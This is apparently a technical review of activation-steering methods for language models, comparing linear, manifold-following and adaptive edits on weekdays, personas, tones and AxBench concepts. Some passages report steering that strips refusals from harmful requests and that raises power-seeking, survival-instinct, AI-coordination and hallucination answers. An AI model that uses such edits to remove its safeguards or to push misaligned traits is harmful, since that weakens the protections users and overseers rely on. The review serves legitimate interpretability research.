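In the largest test of steering at many layers, results improved mainly for reasons other than the number of layers. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, tested steering on 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and love for particular places. To build a vector, they gave the model 400 general statements, half of them after an instruction such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage. An earlier method that used the same data and steered nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on only 49.3% of the concepts.

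The earlier method always took the activations from the same token, one of four that separate the prompt from the answer. The best token turned out to depend on the concept. The new method chooses the one that pays the most attention to the instruction, separately at each layer. These are the success rates in per cent for two fixed tokens and for this choice:

| Concepts | Marker that opens the answer's header | Marker that closes it (earlier method) | Chosen by attention |
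|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5 | 10.3 | 72.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 20.0 | 77.9 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Experts | 36.3 | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Moods | 72.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Average | 61.3 | 49.3 | 78.2 |

A second change, to how prompts were labelled, raised the success rate to about 95%. The earlier method labelled every prompt that contained the instruction as a full example of the concept. But an instruction to be afraid of snakes hardly affects the answer to "What color is the sky?", so Davarmanesh and colleagues labelled each prompt with the amount of attention from its token to the instruction. They found similar improvements in Qwen models and in Llama-3.3-70B.

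Both methods add a fixed vector at nearly every layer, so the near-doubling comes from better vectors. These vectors steered hundreds of concepts that had looked impossible to steer, without more sites or a non-linear edit.

They tested the number of layers separately, on 25 of the concepts. Steering all layers worked best in the 8B model. In the 70B model, steering about 70 layers worked best, but steering half the layers worked almost as well. This is some evidence that steering many layers is better than steering a few, although at a fixed strength per layer, steering more layers also makes the total edit larger. In the experiment with attention heads, where the strength could be tuned separately for each number of heads, steering 5% of the heads achieved nearly the same success rate as steering all of them.

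## Does it help to follow the curved shape of representations?

Language models often represent the values of an ordered concept, such as the days of the week, along a curve. Steering along this curve gives more natural results than steering along a straight line, but only between the two endpoints. Both paths end at the same activation, so following the curve doesn't help if the goal is only to get from Monday to Thursday. For open-ended traits such as humor, methods that learn a curved shape from data do better than a fixed vector in some tests and worse in others.

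### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, so that neighboring days are about 51° apart. A straight line between two days cuts through the inside of the circle. The distance of its midpoint from the center is the cosine of half the angle between the days:

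| From Monday to | Angle | Distance of the midpoint from the center |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.90 |
| Wednesday | 103° | 0.62 |
| Thursday | 154° | 0.22 |

At the center, all seven days have the same readout, so it is impossible to tell which day is meant. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday comes close to this, with readouts of 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. Halfway along the arc, the same readouts are 0.90 and 0.22. Along the straight line, Tuesday and then Wednesday still have the highest readout, but by so little that noise or an unrelated word could easily change the result. Between Monday and Tuesday, the line stays close to the arc, so the curvature matters much less for small steps.

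### Manifold steering

The set of activations that a model naturally produces for a concept is called its activation manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues steer along this set in four steps:

1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B many questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and record the activation at layer 28 of 32.
2. Reduce the activations to the 64 dimensions in which they vary most, and average those that share a correct answer.
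3. Fit a smooth curve, called a spline, through these averages in their known order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.
4. On new questions, replace the activation with each of 50 points along the curve and record the probabilities of the possible answers.

The linear baseline uses 50 points on a straight line instead. Besides weekdays and months, the tasks cover letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which form open curves.

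To judge how natural the steered outputs are, Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary outputs. When the correct answer is Friday, for example, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and most of the rest on Thursday and Saturday. The distance between a steered output p and an ordinary output q is

d = −log(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) + …)

This is zero if the two outputs are identical, and it grows as they overlap less. The table gives the distance to the nearest point on the curve of ordinary outputs, accumulated along the path:

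| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curved path stayed 2.6 to 3 times closer to ordinary outputs than the straight path did. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curved path, but jumped between days that are not neighbors along the straight one. Near the midpoint of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

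The same approach works in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long random walk through the grid, so that it learned which words are neighbors. They fitted a curved surface to the activations. Steering along one dimension of this surface moved the model's predictions up or down the grid with little sideways movement, while linear steering again produced jumps.

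They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, such as a gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday. For weekdays, the fitted curve accounted for 77% of the variation in the paths they found, compared with 42% for a straight line. The figures were similar for months and letters, but for ages the curve accounted for only 47%. They searched only 32 of the dimensions in which ordinary activations vary most, which makes the paths more likely to match the curve than if they had searched all 4,096.

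These comparisons provide little evidence about whether the curve helps steer a model to a particular day. The curve passes exactly through the average activation for Tuesday, so one can steer to Tuesday by aiming for that average directly, without a curve. The curve adds new targets only between the averages, and its value depends on whether those targets are useful.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

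Following the curve probably doesn't help much for weekdays. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly on the way to the next, whereas at layer 28 it changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues explain that an edit at layer 28 is so close to the output that it translates almost directly into token probabilities, while after an edit at layer 2 the later layers can amplify or suppress small differences. The smooth transitions in manifold steering therefore depend partly on steering late in the network.

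They also looked for inputs that would naturally fall between two days, and tried time of day because Monday at 11 p.m. is almost Tuesday. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44–60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's estimate of an event's hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

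Uncertainty between two days was another candidate. When a sentence said that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation stayed near the line from the center of the circle to one of the two days. Greater uncertainty moved it along that line toward the center, not around the circle.

Finally, Gupta and colleagues examined about 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a day of the week. They replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the preceding text mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together. This shift varied between excerpts, so the activations for any one day were widely scattered and seemed to fill the gaps between days. After they subtracted the shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters.

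This last result is encouraging for linear steering. If the context moves all seven days by about the same amount, the vector from Monday to Tuesday stays about the same across texts. A small table of vectors, one for each pair of days, could then work for many texts. But weekdays may be a special case because they are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as color for future work.

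### Steering a numerical estimate

An average can take any value, so the points along its curve are more likely to be meaningful. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

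Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations for a mean of 300 toward those for a mean of 700, aiming for 500. Both distributions had a standard deviation of 100, so the result should have had the same standard deviation. Steering along the curve mostly achieved this. Steering in a straight line also brought the mean to 500 but spread the predictions much too widely, as would be expected if it blends two predictions instead of shifting one. An equal mixture of the two original distributions has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

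Linear probes also show the curve. A probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 worked less well the larger the means it was tested on, so the direction that represents "a larger mean" changes as the mean grows. A fixed vector can follow such a curve only for a short distance. However, the examples included lists with a mean of 500, so a difference-in-means vector from 300 to 500 would probably have worked as well as following the curve.

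### Learning the shape without labels

Manifold steering requires the correct answer to every question and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to do without both by training a small network, a geometry-aware autoencoder, to convert activations into new coordinates. In these coordinates, the distance between two activations matches the difference between the outputs they lead to, and the steering path is the shortest path. The method still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week.

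They repeated the four tasks with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far the outputs strayed from ordinary ones. Their numbers are on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues:

| Task | Possible answers | Straight line | Curve through labelled averages | Learned shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
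| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

Following the learned shape gave more natural outputs on the two tasks with few answers and less natural ones on the other two. It also reached the target more often. On the weekdays task, the intended day was the most likely answer at the end of 76% of paths, compared with 29% for the other two methods.

The comparison is unequal, though, because the learned method replaces all 4,096 entries of the activation, while the two baselines replace only the part that lies in 64 dimensions. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their method to the same 64 dimensions, it did no better than the straight line. They did not test a straight line through all 4,096 dimensions, so the gains may come mostly from replacing more of the activation rather than from following the curved shape of the representations.

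The labelled curve also did no better than the straight line in this rerun, although it was about three times better in the original paper. Neither baseline steered the model much. For weekdays, a day of the week was the most likely next token at only 4–5% of the points along either path. Two paths that barely affect the output will get similar scores. It is unclear why the baselines were so weak, but the advantage of manifold steering seems to depend on details of the implementation.

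### Curveball steering

Most behaviors have no list of answers to compare. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns a shape from activations with and without a behavior. It uses polynomial kernel PCA, which finds the main patterns of variation in the activations' entries and the products of those entries.

Products of coordinates help when the groups differ in a way that their averages don't show. Suppose the activations without a behavior lie near the center of a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and those with it are spread evenly around the edge. The difference-in-means vector is then zero, but the sum of squared coordinates, x₁² + x₂², is close to 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Increasing this sum moves each activation outward in the direction it already points.

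Curveball steering converts the current activation into a small set of such coordinates and adds a fixed vector to them, the difference between the two groups' averages. It then finds an activation that approximately matches the new coordinates and adds back the part of the original activation that the coordinates did not capture.

Raval and colleagues compared it with difference-in-means steering on two small models. For four behaviors, they measured how much steering raised the probability of the matching answer to a two-choice question, in percentage points. For four traits, a language model scored free-form responses from 0 to 100, and the table shows the increase:

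| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humor | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
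| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curveball did better than linear steering in seven of the eight tests with two-choice questions, but in only three of the eight with free-form responses. On Llama, its average gain across the four traits was 28 points, compared with 49 for linear steering.

The linear results for Phi-3.5-mini look suspicious. Linear steering changed none of the four behaviors by more than 3 points, although it raised the four traits by 61 to 90 points in the same model. The steering strengths tested on the two-choice questions may have been too low. Equal values of α don't make the comparison with Curveball fair, because α is a distance between activations in linear steering but a distance in the new coordinates in Curveball.

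Raval and colleagues also have more direct evidence that one vector can be a compromise. They clustered the activations without corrigibility and computed a separate steering vector for each cluster. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall vector, which supports using several vectors, though they need not lie on a smooth curve.

### Kernelized Activation Steering

In Kernelized Activation Steering, nearby examples influence the direction of the edit most. Abdullaev and colleagues weight each example by its distance r from the current activation:

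weight = e^(−r²/2σ²)

The method sets σ to the median distance between examples. An example at distance σ has a weight of 0.61, and one at 3σ has a weight of 0.01. If all the examples are equally far away, their weights are equal and the method moves the activation in exactly the difference-in-means direction. The method can therefore improve on a fixed vector only to the extent that some examples are clearly closer than others.

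In one test, Gemma 2 9B answered multiple-choice questions while a system prompt discouraged the behavior being steered. The table shows the average probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behavior:

| Behavior | No steering | Difference-in-means | Curveball | Kernelized steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 40.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 43.5 |
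| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 55.0 |
| Short-sighted choices | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.7 |

Kernelized steering beat the fixed vector by about 9 to 11 points on three behaviors. On the last two, no method had a noticeable effect. Each behavior had only 50 test questions, so small differences could be due to chance.

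Abdullaev and colleagues also steered three models to stop refusing harmful requests. Kernelized steering succeeded on 86 of 100 requests in Gemma, 96 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 94 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 76, 91 and 94 for difference-in-means. Curveball succeeded on at most two requests in any model. They note that it learned from only 256 examples, while its developers had used 1,500 to 2,000. A fixed vector worked well with the same 256, so Curveball's extra flexibility needs more data.

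Two further results cast doubt on whether the gains come from following the shape of the data. A cruder version of kernelized steering, using only 64 of the examples, raised the corrigibility score from 43.5 to 51.8. But in the refusal test, the cruder version cut the success rate in Llama from 94% to 3%. If the gains depended on following the shape accurately, it should have done worse in both tests.

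The method also worked with just one harmful and one harmless prompt. In Gemma and Qwen, it then removed refusals about as often as difference-in-means and did less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. Two points don't define a curve, so the advantage must come from something else, such as the size of the edit or its dependence on the current activation.

### Personas, tone and honesty

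The best evidence for an open-ended trait comes from *PersonaManifold* by Xu, Xu and Wu (2026). They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict. For each persona, they averaged the activations over 40 questions and subtracted the average without a persona. They linked each persona to its nearest neighbors, found the shortest chain between any two personas, and smoothed the chain into a curve.

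The method produces a mixture of two personas by adding the vector for a point on this curve. Each edit therefore adds a constant vector, as in ordinary linear steering, and the curve only determines which one.

Xu and colleagues tested ten points between each of 200 pairs of personas. These are the results in Llama-3.1-8B for the 50 pairs where the curve departed most from a straight line. Consistency is the average similarity between the model's responses at one point, and steady progress is the share of steps at which personality scores moved toward the target persona:

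| Path between two personas | Consistency | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Arc of a sphere | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Chain of real personas | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Smoothed curve | 0.72 | 0.69 |

An arc of a sphere hardly beat the straight line, even though it is also curved. Stepping from one real persona to the next gave almost two thirds of the gain in consistency, so much of the benefit seems to come from staying close to activations that the model produces. For pairs where the curve was nearly straight, all the methods did about equally well. Human raters also preferred the curve, giving its dialogues 3.82 out of 5 for naturalness compared with 3.41. Their ratings matter because repetitive text would also score high on consistency.

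Like the weekday experiments, this one is about mixtures. It doesn't show that following a curve is a better way to reach a persona when examples of that persona are already available. For tone, where the goal is usually only to increase or decrease one quality, the closest evidence comes from the Curveball experiments, which had mixed results for humor, rudeness, excitement and sadness.

There is even less evidence for honesty. Kernelized steering had a clear advantage on hallucination, but the advantage was in making the model choose the hallucinated answer more often, and only in multiple-choice questions. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested, and say it is unclear whether one can infer the shape of such concepts from the model's outputs, as they did for weekdays.

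Steering sycophancy may depend more on using several directions than on following a curve. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that different forms of sycophancy share one main direction, so a single vector can make a model more or less sycophantic overall. The forms differ along other directions, which that vector does not change.

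## Do edits that depend on the current activation work better?

Edits that adapt to the current activation usually steer better than a fixed vector. On some tasks, adapting the strength alone raises the success rate by more than 30 percentage points. The most flexible methods can also steer toward concepts that were not in their training data, and they match or beat prompting on those concepts. However, they need about a million training examples. Few experiments compare simple and flexible edits using the same data and tuning, so it is often unclear how much the flexibility adds.

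### Adapting only the strength

The simplest adaptive edit keeps a fixed direction d and computes the strength from the activation. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do this with a second vector, c, and a constant:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

CLAS applies an affine edit to the activation, with a separate d, c and c₀ for each layer. If d = (1, 0), c = (−1, 0) and c₀ = 2, the edit sets the first coordinate to 2. With the same d, but c = (0, 0.5) and c₀ = 0, it moves (3, 4) by 2 along d and (3, −4) by −2. The edit can therefore push some tokens toward a concept and others away from it.

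The directions come from up to 200 labelled prompts per task, such as requests for C++ code and requests for Python code. Training then adjusts c and c₀ to make the model more likely to write the answers in ten examples. For comparison, Hsu and colleagues steered with the same directions at a fixed strength, which they tuned on the same ten examples.

The 11 tasks included solving maths problems step by step, translating into Chinese or French, and writing in pompous language. The test prompts did not ask for these behaviors, so they had to come from steering. These are the average success rates in percent, for directions from difference-in-means, from a more elaborate kernel-based classifier, and from a random number generator:

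| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | fixed | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 | 46.8 |
| Difference-in-means | adaptive | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 | 58.6 |
| Kernel classifier | fixed | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 51.3 |
| Kernel classifier | adaptive | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 | 58.9 |
| Random | fixed | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Random | adaptive | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 46.5 |

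With the kernel classifier's directions, adaptive strength raised success by 35 points on avoiding repetition, 34 on maths and 22 on translation. It made almost no difference to success on positive sentiment or refusal, and slightly reduced it on pompous language. A plausible reason is that a change of tone needs about the same push at every token, while a maths solution needs different pushes at different points.

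The training objective alone does not explain the gain. When Hsu and colleagues used that objective to train one fixed strength per layer, success in Qwen was 54.3%, lower than with the hand-tuned strength. Adapting to the input is also not enough alone. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, which uses a classifier to decide how much of a fixed strength each activation gets, did about as well as a fixed strength in the same test.

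Adaptive strength can also produce outputs that a fixed strength cannot. In one experiment, the model had to return a negative version of a document, a positive version and an exact copy, all in one structured output. CLAS succeeded in all four models. No fixed strength did, because a fixed strength shifts the sentiment of the whole output in the same direction.

The results for random directions make it hard to attribute the gains from adaptive strength to strength alone. In Qwen, a random direction with adaptive strength beat both carefully chosen directions with fixed strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS trains about 131,000 parameters across 32 layers. Since each layer has its own direction, training can combine the 32 directions in different proportions for each token, which amounts to choosing a new direction. Good directions still outperformed random ones by 10 to 22 points. Separating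 the effects of direction and strength would require repeating the experiment at a single layer.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the steering strength instead of training it. The method records activations on prompts where the model already shows the behavior and finds the region that contains 95% of them. It then moves each new activation along the difference-in-means vector as far as possible without leaving this region. If the line along this vector misses the region, the method stops at the point on the line closest to the region.

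Suppose the region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0) and the vector points along the first axis. The activation (0, 0) moves by 6, to the far edge of the disc, and (0, 1) moves by 5.73. Moving along the vector can't bring (0, 3) into the disc, so it moves by 4. The strength comes from solving a quadratic equation, which makes the edit non-linear even though its direction is fixed.

Across six models and seven datasets, this method averaged a steering score of 0.38, compared with 0.15 for a fixed vector at α = 1 and 0.20 at α = 1.5. The comparison included only those two fixed strengths, and the higher one did better, so a properly tuned fixed vector might have scored closer to 0.38.

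### Learning the direction as well

LoReFT, the subspace edit from the section on distributed steering, also trains the direction. If its subspace has only one dimension, its formula becomes

h′ = h + ((w − r)·h + b)r

This is the CLAS formula with d = r, c = w − r and c₀ = b, so the two methods can make the same edits at a given layer. CLAS takes its direction from labelled prompts, while LoReFT learns its direction from example answers, along with its other parameters.

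Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with a close relative of LoReFT, also with one dimension per layer, and with LoRA fine-tuning. Averaged over the four models, the success rates in percent were:

| Example answers | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.3 | 68.3 | 68.8 |
| 100 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| 450 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 81.2 |

A ready-made direction helps a lot with 10 examples but hardly at all with 100. The advantage with 10 examples comes largely from one task, making the model answer harmful requests. ReFT and LoRA succeeded on at most 2% of these requests, compared with 65–88% for CLAS. Without this task, CLAS's lead over ReFT falls from 11 points to 4. CLAS also used the labelled prompts, while the other two methods did not.

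Editing more dimensions did not reliably help. Editing four dimensions per layer instead of one raised ReFT's success rate in Qwen from 76.8% to 80.8% but lowered it in Llama-3.1-70B from 84.9% to 67.0%. These figures again exclude the harmful requests. The drop in Llama could be overfitting, since there were only ten examples.

AxBench results suggest that a better fixed vector can provide much of LoReFT's gain over difference-in-means. Like LoReFT, ReFT-r1 learns from example texts, but it steers with a fixed vector. At layer 20, it achieved 61% of that gain in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 68% in the larger one.

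So on AxBench, the direction was a large part of the problem. The CLAS experiments don't show whether this was also true of their tasks, because they didn't include a fixed vector trained on the same ten answers.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector changes both the angle and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separate the two with the formula

h′ = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

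Here s is the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine of the target angle, and β multiplies the length. For example, if h = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and γ = 0.8, then β = 1 gives (4, 3), a pure rotation, and β = 1.2 gives (4.8, 3.6), which has the same angle but is 20% longer.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness. Giving all activations the same length made little difference to how well linear classifiers recognized these concepts. Classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. This supports the idea behind rotation, that the angle encodes the concept.

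However, keeping the length constant made the model worse at predicting ordinary text when steering was strong. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, while steering success changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Rotating an activation toward s shrinks the rest of its content. If the activation starts out perpendicular to s, rotating it to γ = 0.7 leaves the rest at 71% of its original size, or 86% with β = 1.2. Moving the activation along s until it reaches the same angle leaves the rest unchanged, and this edit did less damage than rotation in the experiments.

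A longer activation probably helps because later layers add their outputs to it and change it proportionally less. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that it has more capacity for other information, but because of normalization, the next attention or feedforward step receives the same input whatever β is.

Rotating activations to a target angle therefore has no clear advantage over moving them along a fixed direction by a different amount for each token. Restoring the original length after adding a constant vector also made little difference. The benefit seems to come from setting the strength separately for each token, which matters most when activation lengths vary a lot, as in Gemma. All the tests used one layer per model, so length could matter differently at other layers.

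### Following a classifier's gradient

K-Steering lets the direction vary too. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, train a small neural network to recognize several attributes from an activation. It has two hidden layers and produces one score for each attribute. To steer, they calculate how a tiny change to each entry of the activation would change the average score of the desired attributes. This list of effects is the gradient, and they move the activation along it:

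h′ = h + α × gradient of the average target score

Scores for unwanted attributes can be subtracted, which pushes the activation away from them. Suppose the aim is a casual and concise tone, and the classifier has learned the following scores for an activation (x, y):

casual = 2 ReLU(x)

concise = 2 ReLU(y) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

At (0.5, 1), increasing x raises only the casual score and increasing y raises only the concise score. The gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and their average is (1, 1). A step with α = 0.5 moves the activation to (1, 1.5), which raises both scores by 1.

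At (2, 1), increasing x further would make the text less concise. The gradients are (2, 0) for the casual score and (−2, 2) for the concise score, which average to (0, 1). The same step size now leads to (2, 1.5), which raises the concise score by 1 and leaves the casual score unchanged. Adding two fixed vectors would push both activations in the same direction, even where increasing x lowers the concise score as much as it raises the casual score.

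Oozeer and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on six conversational tones and ten debating styles. For each combination of attributes, they looked for the largest strength at which a language model still judged the text coherent. They did the same for difference-in-means vectors, which they averaged when there were several targets. A separate classifier on the last layer then measured the rise in the probability of the target attributes. The averages over five combinations of model and dataset are:

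| Attributes at once | Difference-in-means | K-Steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

K-Steering was designed for several attributes, but its largest absolute advantage is with one. Both methods have little effect with three.

The advantage is also much smaller in the text the models wrote. Oozeer and colleagues took the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences and had a language model compare the texts. It rated K-Steering higher in 10 of them, sometimes by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following one classifier's gradient may produce activations that score highly on another classifier of the same design without changing the text as much.

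K-Steering's advantage over difference-in-means disappeared in tests on Llama-3.2-3B that steered all layers and covered a wide range of strengths. Over six pairs of debating styles, each with one style to adopt and one to avoid, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and difference-in-means 0.78. Taking several small steps and recomputing the gradient each time gave similar scores, but the computation grows with the number of steps.

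### Generating an edit from a description

The methods described so far need new training for every concept or set of concepts. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates settings for another network, to produce a steering vector from a description such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the model to be steered, and training adjusts it until its vectors make the model write the desired texts. The training data contain more than a million examples, 72 for each of about 16,000 AxBench concepts.

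Sun and colleagues compared three versions. The first receives only the description, so its vector for a given concept is the same for every prompt. The second also receives the text of the user's prompt. The third receives the model's activations on that prompt. All three add a single vector at every token, but in the last two the vector differs between prompts.

FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, goes further and computes a different edit for each token, in several steps. A small transformer block reads the description, the current activation and the activations at earlier tokens, and outputs a direction of movement v. The activation moves a short distance, and the block computes a new direction from the new position:

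next h = h + (T/N) × v(h, time, description)

N is the number of steps, normally 3, and T sets the total strength. If v were the same everywhere, the steps would add up to ordinary steering with strength T. Jin and colleagues trained the block on the same collection of concepts and varied T at random between 0.5 and 2, so that one trained block works at many strengths. They also penalized similar directions for different concepts. Without this penalty, the score on unseen concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.932.

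Both methods can handle concepts that were not in their training data. The AxBench scores for such concepts, on the usual scale from 0 to 2, are:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt text | 0.480 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| FLAS, one step | 0.837 | not reported |
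| FLAS, three steps | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.762 | 1.091 |

The HyperSteer rows are some of the best evidence that adapting to the input helps, because they all use the same training data. Letting the vector depend on the model's activations raised the score by 0.24 in the smaller model and 0.30 in the larger one. Part of this gain may come from the network being larger, since it has additional attention layers to read the activations.

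FLAS clearly beat prompting in the 2B model. Repeating the test with all 500 unseen concepts, instead of a random 100, gave almost the same score, 1.003. In the 9B model, the lead of 0.022 is too small to count as a win, because choosing a different 100 concepts could shift the 2B model's score by nearly twice that much. Jin and colleagues also took the prompting scores from earlier papers, which used a different list of unseen concepts.

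Other details of the test may have favored FLAS. The generated texts could run to 256 tokens, compared with 128 in the original AxBench experiments, which gives a concept more room to appear. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training texts and judged the results, so a method that learns to imitate those texts may score higher. The unseen concepts are SAE feature labels from the same source as the training concepts, and some labels are nearly the same, such as "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". On the other hand, FLAS used the same strength for every concept, while most of the competing methods had their strength tuned for each concept.

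AxBench also does not check whether the steered text is true. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the model had to explain why city lights hide the stars while FLAS steered it toward numerical references. The model's answer attributed a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency and mentioned "$1,200 in damages to the environment". These figures look invented, but the answer got full marks for following the instruction.

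One-step FLAS scored 0.837, and its gain over HyperSteer was larger than the gain from adding more steps. It may do well because its edits differ between tokens. In the three-step version, the edits at two tokens of the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29.

Two more steps raised the score by another 0.18. The gain may come from following a curved path, but each step also passes the activation through the block again, which makes the network deeper. Adding blocks to the three-step version did not help. A one-step version with three blocks would be a better control because it would have the depth without the intermediate steps.

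The amount of training data mattered at least as much as the design. FLAS did worse than prompting when trained on 1,900 concepts and overtook it somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. ReFT-r1 learns each vector from only 72 examples, so its lower score doesn't show that a fixed vector is inadequate. However, the version of HyperSteer that reads only the description was trained on all 16,000 concepts and scored 0.512 on seen concepts in the 2B model, about the same as ReFT-r1. This suggests that more data alone does not make fixed vectors much better, at least in that model.

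*UniSteer* (2026) also uses a flow guided by a text description, and applies it to personas, truthfulness, AxBench concepts and prompts with up to ten constraints. It improved truthfulness in all three models tested, but was the best method in only one of them. Edits trained for one concept at a time were still competitive on some concepts.

### Changing coordinates, shifting and changing back

A different way to get a flexible edit is to find coordinates in which a simple shift works. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Beyond Linear Activation Steering*, propose steering through invertible transformations, which lose no information and can be reversed exactly. In general, such an edit has the form

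h′ = f⁻¹(f(h) + shift)

Suppose the activations for a concept lie on the curve y = x², and take f(x, y) = (x, y − x²). This map flattens the curve into a straight line. Adding 1 to the first new coordinate and changing back gives

(x, y) → (x + 1, y + 2x + 1)

The edit takes (0, 0) to (1, 1), (1, 1) to (2, 4) and (2, 4) to (3, 9), so it follows the curve y = x². No fixed vector could do this, because the shift, (1, 2x + 1), depends on x. The shift is still affine in h, so a matrix plus a fixed vector would be enough. For a curve such as y = x³, the shift would contain x² and the edit would be non-linear.

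An invertible edit keeps different activations different. Turning every activation to the same angle was not invertible, because it sent both (3, 4) and (0, 5) to (4, 3). An invertible edit can still disturb other concepts, because it may change their readouts even though it preserves all the information.

If f is affine, with f(h) = Bh + m, a constant shift in the new coordinates reduces to h′ = h + B⁻¹ × shift, which adds an ordinary steering vector. Affine coordinates can still make steering strengths easier to compare across attributes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) rescales each attribute's coordinate so that its negative examples average −1 and its positive examples average 1. If the original averages are 2 and 6, an activation at 5 gets the value 0.5, and a shift of 1 in the new coordinate is a shift of 2 in the old one.

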